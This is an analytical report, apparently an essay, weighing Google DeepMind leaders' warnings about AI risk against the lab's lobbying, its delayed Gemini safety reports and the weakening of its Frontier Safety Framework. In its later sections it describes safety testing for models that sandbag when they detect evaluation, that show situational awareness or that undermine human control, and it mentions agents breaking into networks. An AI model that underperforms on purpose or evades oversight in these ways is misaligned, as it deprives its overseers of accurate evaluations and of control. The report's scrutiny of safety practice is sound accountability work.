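# Does Google DeepMind's safety practice match its leaders' public statements on AI risk?

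## What DeepMind's leaders have said about AI risk

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which is owned by the holding company Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another in-house research group, in 2023. The laboratory became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's leading Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It now builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, released in numbered generations.

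Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive until 5 August 2026 and is now its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Legg is DeepMind's chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

For years, both men have warned that such a system could be catastrophic while trying to build it. Critics say the company's conduct falls short of the warnings. Defenders point to its safety research and its safety reports, which have recently become more detailed. The dispute depends partly on what the two men said, because a warning, a request to governments and a promise do not bind a company in the same way.

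### Statements from 2011 to 2025

Legg's warnings are the oldest. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, a year after he helped found DeepMind, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Hassabis later became a regular public voice on AI risk. In January 2023, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, he told TIME magazine that he was against moving fast and breaking things, the old Facebook motto. generationux's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Urges Caution on AI*, a summary of that profile, describes his message as a public call for caution and regulation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known document of the period, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*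 (2026), a recurring report card on AI companies from a campaigning non-profit, lists Hassabis, Legg and the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, among the signatories. That October Hassabis said the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI."

The tone of the next two years was more mixed. Writing in Fortune (2024) with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, Hassabis argued that "we have to be both bold and responsible" and that human ingenuity would solve the problems given enough time and care. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. At the same summit, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said the biggest risk could be missing out. The Future of Life Institute says that DeepMind's leaders regularly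 discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not. This difference matters for the rest of the report because Google owns DeepMind.

Legg told Axios that spring that AI "can and should be regulated". Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, quoted a June 2025 WIRED interview in which Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within five to ten years. He said that if all went well, "it should be an era of maximum human flourishing", with travel to the stars, and that this would "begin to happen in 2030".

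Hassabis's remarks about the galaxy are compatible with the extinction statement. He has said throughout that AGI would be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented if people build and deploy it responsibly, and a person can believe that while also believing that a careless version could kill everyone. There is more tension between his saying that society needs more time and his leading (or having led) one of the few organisations that determine how much time it gets.

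### Statements in 2026

Ahead of the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that hardware shortages were holding AI back and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. In February, at a summit in Delhi, he called for urgent research into AI's threats and for "smart regulation" of "the real risks", Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) reported. By May, the rival laboratory Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Hassabis called it "a good warning shot across the bow" in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

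On 14 July, Hassabis made his fullest proposal, asking the United States to set up a standards body for frontier models, meaning the most capable models at the time. He based it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would legally have to pass them before being released in the American market. If the situation became more serious, the body could take stricter measures, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

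In the essay, Hassabis wrote that the technical risks are solvable only with enough time and space to get the next step right, and added, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that." In the accompanying interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he had briefed the Trump administration and the heads of rival laboratories, and that he wanted the watchdog operating "before year-end". Semafor interpreted the essay as a call for a possible mandated pause, which slightly overstates it, since Hassabis wrote of a slowdown and did not say who would decide that one was necessary.

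In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the release of frontier models for safety without halting research altogether. Hassabis backed him on X, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Legg was slightly less enthusiastic in a Financial Times interview, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He called the proposal worth considering and said the parties still had to discuss seriously how to carry it out. He was firmer on the principle, saying that AI was advancing very fast and the industry must not let capability run ahead of safety. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028.

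Legg gave that interview as he, Hassabis and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on what AGI will mean for society. In one of the first essays, DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping AI models' written reasoning open to human inspection. According to 凤凰网, they saw a worrying decline in this openness in GPT-6 Astra, a model from DeepMind's rival OpenAI, and suggested that regulation could help where competition weakens the incentive to be transparent. Manyika said the only race Google wanted to take part in was the race to get the technology right. Two months earlier, Hassabis had described the whole field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

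Hassabis made the last major statement of the year in Dublin on 14 October, after a run of incidents in which AI agents (programs that act on computers by themselves) had broken into networks. "I think these (hacking incidents) are early warning shots for us," he said, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said the systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major incidents, but could become so over the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure them. He again called for an international body and for certification "proportionate with the risks". However, he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for such controls, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

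### Beliefs, requests and promises

Most of these statements, including the extinction sentence, Legg's 2011 ranking and the "warning shots", express beliefs about how dangerous AI is or may become. A company can't break a belief as it could a promise, but its conduct can make its leaders look insincere or reckless. An executive can always reply that others would build AGI less carefully, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is his real reason.

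The July plan and the calls for smart regulation are requests to governments. A company can undermine them, most plainly by lobbying against the kind of law its leaders say they want, or it can act on them before any law requires it. Hassabis wants frontier laboratories to put enough resources into safety research, submit models for outside testing before release and publish model cards with technical details. A model card is published with a model and summarises its abilities, limits and safety testing. Google can do all of this without a new law, so his list is a fair standard for judging Gemini, even though he addressed it to the US government.

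Promises about the company's own conduct are much rarer in the interviews. When Legg said that capability must not outrun safety, he was speaking of the industry and did not say what DeepMind would do if it happened. The promises are in written documents. In 2018, Hassabis and Legg signed a pledge to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI Principles, its published rules for its own use of AI, ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance from 2018 until February 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on testing and transparency usually known as the Seoul commitments.

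That same month the laboratory published its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for finding and handling severe risks from its strongest models. Its central term is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which an ability, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack, could let a model cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. An alert threshold is a lower test result that warns that the model may be near that level. Outside testers can check some of this work, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A company can break commitments like these outright, and outsiders can sometimes detect it.

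### The hunger strike outside the London office

In September 2025 two protesters tried to get Hassabis to make a public commitment based on his beliefs. Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was already fasting outside Anthropic's. Denys Sheremet joined Trazzi. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reproduced Trazzi's statement. It urged DeepMind's managers and staff to do all they could to stop the race to AGI, and asked Hassabis to "publicly state that DeepMind will halt the development of frontier AI models" on condition that all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

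Under such an arrangement, called a conditional pause, a company would stop only if its main rivals stopped too. Trazzi chose it because he thought Hassabis had almost conceded the point already. Hassabis had said that racing makes AI unsafe and that the world must coordinate, so in Trazzi's view he should have no trouble saying that he would stop if everyone else did. Trazzi ended his fast after a week for health reasons and Sheremet continued for longer, but neither obtained the statement.

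Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought a hunger strike was a poor tactic. They argued that it works when the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and that a few outsiders were unlikely to move an AI company that way. They also argued that the other companies would never agree to stop unless the American government made them, so it would be more useful to ask Hassabis to lobby for a government halt. Trazzi replied that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain and that the request was reasonable given what Hassabis had said. He added that the strike was drawing press interviews and that Google and DeepMind employees had stopped in the street to offer support.

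The objection about the other companies is a good one, but it also weakens the case for refusing. A general agreement was so unlikely that DeepMind had almost nothing to lose by saying yes. For the same reason, saying yes would not have restrained anyone by itself. It would have been valuable because it put DeepMind's position on record, where rivals and governments could build on it.

### Hassabis's answer in Davos

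Four months later, at Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg put nearly the same proposition to Hassabis. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He added that he had always dreamed of the leading developers collaborating scientifically as AGI drew near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

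Hassabis's answer to Chang only partly meets the strikers' demand. Chang's hypothetical was in substance the same as Trazzi's, but Trazzi wanted a statement that DeepMind *will* halt. Chang asked whether Hassabis would *advocate* a pause, and Hassabis publicly said he thought he would. A chief executive can advocate a pause, lose the argument inside Alphabet and keep training models without breaking his word. Hassabis has also since left the post he held when he answered.

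Hassabis's answer also leaves most of the practical terms undefined. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing statements about a pause from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, objected that no company would commit to moving first and that nobody had defined what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. Hassabis also did not specify which companies count as "all the others", whether they include Chinese ones, or how anyone would verify that training had stopped. His July essay fills one of these gaps, since a standards body would at least give the laboratories somewhere to coordinate, but it does not define what would trigger a pause. His support for a pause sounds sincere, but as it stands it is a preference that no later decision by Google could violate.

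### Google's positions on AI bills

Requests for regulation are easier to test, because legislators have been writing bills that Google can support or oppose. The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's index lists the positions that Google and groups close to it had taken by 3 June 2026.

| Law or bill | Who took the position | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Google DeepMind | Opposed classing general-purpose models as "high-risk" | Would stifle innovation; rules should target downstream applications |
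| California SB 1047 (2024) | Google DeepMind | Opposed | Would burden developers; state oversight can fragment regulation |
| California SB 53 (2025) | TechNet, a trade group that represents Google | Opposed | Scope too broad; disclosures could expose trade secrets or worsen security flaws |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups with ties to Google | Opposed | Possible conflict with federal policy; restrictions too broad |
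| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Computer & Communications Industry Association, of which Google is a member | Opposed | None listed |
| State AI rules in general (2025) | Google DeepMind | Asked for federal leadership | State rules could hinder innovation |

The institute paraphrased the reasons, and half the entries rest on trade groups' positions, so this is weak evidence about Google itself. Meta also belongs to the association that opposed the Illinois bill, and a member may disagree with its association. The appendix lists DeepMind and its parent company under one heading, so it cannot show whether Hassabis or Legg agreed with any of these positions. Still, it lists no AI safety bill that Google endorsed.

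Google's explanation, as far as these entries give one, is that rules should come from the federal government and should not hold back innovation. This fits what Hassabis has asked for. His proposed standards body would be federal, he wants it to grow into an international scheme, and he told Axios in Paris that rules work only when most nations agree to them. On this reading, Google's opposition to a patchwork of state laws does not conflict with its leaders' support for a single national law.

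A company can prefer federal rules without opposing state laws in the meantime. Anthropic also says it would prefer federal rules, yet it endorsed both SB 53 and the Illinois bill. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill too, while arguing for a common baseline among the states. Google's position on the EU's AI Act is even harder to reconcile with its leaders' statements, because the Act is a single law across the EU and the complaint about a patchwork of rules does not apply. Google argued that regulators should leave general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and focus on the applications people build on them. In July 2026 Hassabis asked for nearly the opposite, a body that tests the general-purpose models themselves and can eventually keep them off the market.

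He may have changed his mind as the models grew stronger, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence six weeks before his essay appeared. The record up to then supports the institute's recommendation that the company align its policy positions with its leaders' safety statements. Neither Hassabis nor Legg had promised that Google would support any particular bill, so the record does not show a broken promise.

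## Safety reports published with Gemini models

Critics have focused most on Gemini 2.5 Pro when comparing Google's written promises with its practice. In spring 2025, Google released what it called its most intelligent model to the public three weeks before publishing any account of the model's safety tests. Google's safety reports have since become much longer.

### What Google promised in Seoul

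Google was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments, according to the UK government's announcement. The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, the day the UK government first published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some press reports, including articles in TIME and Fortune, wrongly date the summit to February 2024.

In paragraph I of the text, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments. In paragraph VII they promise "public transparency" about how they carry all this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain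 "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks. The text sets no publication deadline and doesn't define deployment.

Google had made a similar promise at the White House in July 2023. It agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Each report was to include the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

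### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a safety report with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google made such limited releases to collect feedback and improve the model, and that it would publish the card at the production launch.

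Google then published the documents in stages. The table draws on reporting by TIME and Fortune, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), and a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published | What it contained on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
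| 16 April | 22 | Model card, six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's | A brief section on safety tests and nothing on outside testing |
| 28 April | 34 | Update with a 17-page document | Results of specific evaluations, with "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking; a mention of unnamed "third-party external testers" |
| 9 May | 45 | Further update of the card | A promise of a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available |
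| June | About 90 | Technical report on the 2.5 series | A fuller account of the models; outside testers still unnamed |

Critics complained that the report was late, that it lacked detail, and that the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its public release. The evidence differs for each complaint, so each needs a separate answer.

### Whether the report was late

The report was late by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether the delay broke a promise, since neither the Seoul text nor the White House pledge, as Fortune quoted it, includes a deadline for publishing a report. Some commentators have defended Google on this ground, and they are right about the wording. But a safety report is most useful to people who are still deciding whether and how to use a model, and by mid-April a great many people were already using this one.

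The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the Seoul commitments do not exempt experimental models and Google had already launched this one publicly. Days before Doshi spoke, Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". A company can reasonably try an unfinished model on a small group before it writes the final report, which is roughly what Doshi described, but this release was far larger.

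Google said it had finished its safety tests before the release. If so, it could have published a summary on 25 March, which also makes the delay harder to excuse. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that the tests were not finished even in mid-April. He said it was also possible that Google had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Unfinished testing would be the more serious failing, because paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true, but a report on the day of release would have settled the question.

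### Whether it was thin

Bankston called the April card "meager" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. The update twelve days later addressed part of this criticism by adding details of specific evaluations.

Google did not say who outside the company had tested the model. Fortune had asked directly whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it, and the spokesperson's statement did not address the question. The phrase "third-party external testers" does not show whether any government was involved, though government involvement is the example paragraph VIII gives. PauseAI calls the omission an explicit violation, and the wording supports this charge better than the complaint about lateness. Paragraph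 VIII has no deadline either, as Google could point out, but a company does not need months to work out who tested its model, and it is hard to see what commercial secret the names would have revealed.

In August, five months after the model became public, Google first named the outside groups it had given access. In answer to questions from TIME, it said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

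### When the UK institute got the model

Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. This timing matters more than the length of the model card, because government testers who find a serious problem after release can ask for a fix but can no longer persuade the company to hold the model back until the problem is fixed.

However, the Seoul text is a poor basis for calling this a breach. Under it, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the governments it specifically mentions are those of the countries where companies are headquartered. DeepMind is based in London, but Google is headquartered in the United States. Google could have skipped the British institute and still complied with the letter of paragraph I, provided it had assessed the model properly in some other way. Under the commitments,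 it matters more whether the American institute had the model before release, and Google did not answer that question when Fortune asked in April.

The late access is still hard to reconcile with Google's account of its own practice. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. In its August statement, it described "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" as part of its development process and said Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Most readers would take that to mean checks before release. The late access also falls short of the outside testing before release that Hassabis proposed the following summer.

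### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign, and the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made three requests:

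- Google DeepMind should treat a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should say which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that it stood by its "transparent" testing and reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The reply did not define deployment or give a timeline. For one model, the names Google gave TIME partly met the third request, but Google gave no timing for the private testers.

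Ministers received a parliamentary question in early July about what assessment they had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark answered on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in regular discussion with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's latest safety framework but did not say whether the company had complied. Her department houses the institute, so the government was well placed to know when the institute had received the model. Peter Kyle, who headed the department, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by the time of the letter the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

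### Rivals' reports and the value of the commitments

Other AI companies also published safety reports that were late or brief, or published none. By late August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card. OpenAI also declined to write a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because it was nearby.

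This comparison is a fair answer to the charge that Google was unusually careless. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Google broke a promise, because the promise was Google's own. The comparison also omits OpenAI's release of two new models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, the day Google published its short card. OpenAI published a technical safety report with them, so a same-day report was possible for a company under the same competitive pressure.

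Others who follow the subject accept that Google fell short but doubt that it matters much. The commitments are vague, and a company could satisfy most of them with a bad safety plan and a well-written report. One reply is that governments have testing institutes largely so that models can be tested before release, so a company that withholds early access weakens these institutes however the commitments are worded. I would add that publishing a summary of tests already done is much easier for Google than the slowdown its leaders have said they might support. Its failure to publish on time is therefore a reason to doubt that it would keep a harder promise under pressure. It is only a modest reason, since a company may neglect paperwork and still take a dangerous test result seriously.

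### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Google published its next reports with less delay and more detail. In April 2025 it had said it would publish a full report only "once per model family", and Bankston worried that specially adapted versions would escape scrutiny. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, partly addressed that concern by covering one such version separately, though it referred readers to the June report for more detail on the series.

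Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework the same month. The report covered four areas in which Google thought severe harm most likely, and treated misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a further area still under exploration. For each of the four, Google worked out how the harm might come about. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it looked for situations in which the model could help an attacker enough to cause severe additional harm. Outside groups had tested the model, but Google again did not name them. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter objected that if Google had named the testers, they could at least have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release.

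Google later delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. A delay is evidence of caution only if a company less concerned about safety would have released the model sooner. If Google delayed the model because it performed poorly, the delay isn't evidence of how Google weighs safety against speed, since any company has commercial reasons to hold back a weak model. A delay caused by a failed safety test or an unfinished safeguard would have been evidence of caution.

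The release of Gemini 4 Argon is more informative. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google first gave it to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Attackers could also use a model that finds such flaws, so there is a good safety reason to give defenders early access. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) attributed the delay in wider access to further safety and performance testing, so it is unclear how much of the delay was for safety. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers thirteen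 days later, on 13 October. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described Google's approach to the model's safety the same day.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages, over ten times the length of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. In it, Google assesses the model against Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (people no longer being able to reliably direct or stop an AI system). In the weapons section, Google also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which matters because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

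Google trains the model to behave safely, adds protections that operate while it is answering, monitors accounts after launch, and reserves some access for vetted users. It also tests how well the protections against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them.

The report has a section on independent outside testing for each of the three kinds of misuse, a clear improvement on a card that did not mention outside testing at all. It has no such section for loss-of-control levels, although loss of control is the danger closest to the extinction warning that Hassabis and Legg signed. The sections on outside testing also fall short of what the parliamentarians asked for unless they name the testers and give the dates each had access to the model.

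Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and made it available on 10 November, four weeks after Argon's public release. By comparison, about eight months separated Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. If Google gave outside testers 30 days, the upper limit Hassabis has proposed, they would have had to start testing Carbon before Argon was released. A well-staffed institute could do this, but it would have little time to learn from one release before the next.

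### Why the reports grew

Google may have written fuller reports because it wanted to, because critics embarrassed it, or because new laws required them. The timing fits all three explanations, since the parliamentarians' letter came less than three months before the Gemini 3 Pro report and the legal duties began over the same period.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties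 in August 2026. Google signed the accompanying code of practice, under which companies send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model, generally by the time it goes on the market.

These laws have a deadline and a regulator, which the Seoul commitments lacked. They probably explain much of the improvement in punctuality by the time of Argon, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53 was not yet in force when Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro. SB 53 also requires only summaries, so a report of more than 90 pages goes well beyond it. The EU code accounts for some of the extra length, since a company that must write a detailed report for a regulator can publish much of it with little extra work. Criticism seems to have had less effect on whether Google names its testers, which it still avoided doing in November 2025, three months after the letter.

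Google deserves some credit for publishing more than California requires. But its long report on a model with serious cyber abilities suggests that a company can manage the risks of disclosure by choosing carefully what to publish, which weakens the objection to SB 53 from Google's trade group, TechNet. The improvement in Google's reporting also supports Hassabis's argument for binding rules better than it supports the voluntary stage he wants to start with.

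## The Frontier Safety Framework and how outsiders grade it

Google tests each Gemini model against its own Frontier Safety Framework, so its safety reports can only be as strict as that framework. The framework is also the closest Google has come to promising in writing what it would do if a model became dangerous. The acknowledgements in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* list Hassabis and Legg among the leaders of the work on version 1, so the framework's wording is better evidence of their own position than Google's stance on legislation.

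### How the framework works

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The fourth combines misalignment with the risk that models speed up AI research to a pace society can't cope with.

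For each domain, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets a Critical Capability Level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google tests for this with "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and extra computing time to bring out its full ability.

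When a model reaches the lower alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans would add security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. They would also add deployment measures that make a dangerous ability harder to use, such as training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use and banning accounts. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

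A model that reaches the critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model only after an internal "governance function" accepts the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level for AI research, Google needs the same approval before high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating that research.

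### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cyber threshold

In February 2026 Google applied the previous version of these rules, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google ran additional cyber tests on the new model, both with and without Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer.

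Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and, like Gemini 3 Pro, reached the alert threshold. Google judged that it still did not help attackers enough to reach the critical level. Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for the extra computation, and it seemed no more capable even with a lot of computation. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place and released the model, which did not need a safety case.

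An alert threshold is most useful before a model crosses it. While models stay below the threshold, Google assumes that nothing it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. After Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, Google could no longer assume this and had to judge how far each new model was from the critical level. The model card gives no cyber score, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

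The card is more informative about other domains, where the model stayed below the alert thresholds. On a set of AI research tasks it scored 1.27, where 1 represents human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. In manipulation tests, the odds that it changed people's beliefs were up to 3.6 times those of a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. It also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently, but its results on the other awareness tests were mixed. The card does not give the thresholds, so readers can see that the model is improving but not how close it is to reaching them.

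### How the four versions differ

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework since May 2024. Its coverage has improved most on misalignment, the danger closest to the leaders' warnings. Version 1 left misalignment to future work. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had an exploratory section on models that deliberately undermine human control, and in version 3.0 Google called its misalignment section "illustrative only". Version 3.1 was the first to include an approval process for misalignment, using a tracked capability level, a new kind of threshold for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the misalignment threshold if it is so stealthy and aware of its situation that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards.

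| | Version 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Hold on deployment or development, or "additional protocols" | Plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold; release needs approval | As in 3.0 |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Three councils, as examples | Unnamed "governance function" | As in 3.0, with a short governance section |
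| Rivals' behaviour | Not mentioned | Google's adoption "may depend" on theirs | Their weaker safeguards count when Google judges misuse risk | As in 3.0 |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Critical level, exploratory | As in 3.0 |
| Misalignment | Future work | Exploratory section | Illustrative section | Tracked level with approval process |
| Internal use | Some monitoring, at higher safeguard levels | Monitoring of high-stakes deployments | Safety case before large-scale use of models at AI-research levels | Approval before high-risk use, also at the misalignment level |

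Google also extended the approval rule to more releases. Version 2.0 required approval of a safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Seven weeks after version 2.0, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", and such a release could have fallen outside the rule even if the model had reached a critical level. Since version 3.0, the rule has applied to external releases generally. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

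Over the same period, the critical levels became harder to measure. Version 1 gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 2 instead used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and since version 3.0 the text has referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A cyber level in version 2 specified a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs, but the framework no longer includes that number. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the new definitions as "sharpened" to pick out the most critical threats. The new definitions may fit the threats better, but an outsider would find it harder to show that a model had crossed a critical level.

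### Whether Google voided a promise to pause

In version 1, Google wrote that if a model reached the alert stage before suitable safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols," such as more precise tests. So Google did not promise to pause in every such case. It did promise that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security, and that none at that level would go into use without appropriate safeguards.

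Even this wording disappointed some readers at the time, and one critic titled an Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Google then weakened the wording. Under version 2, a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google removed that sentence in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1. Google gave no reason in the new text, and Flynn and colleagues did not mention the deletion in their announcement.

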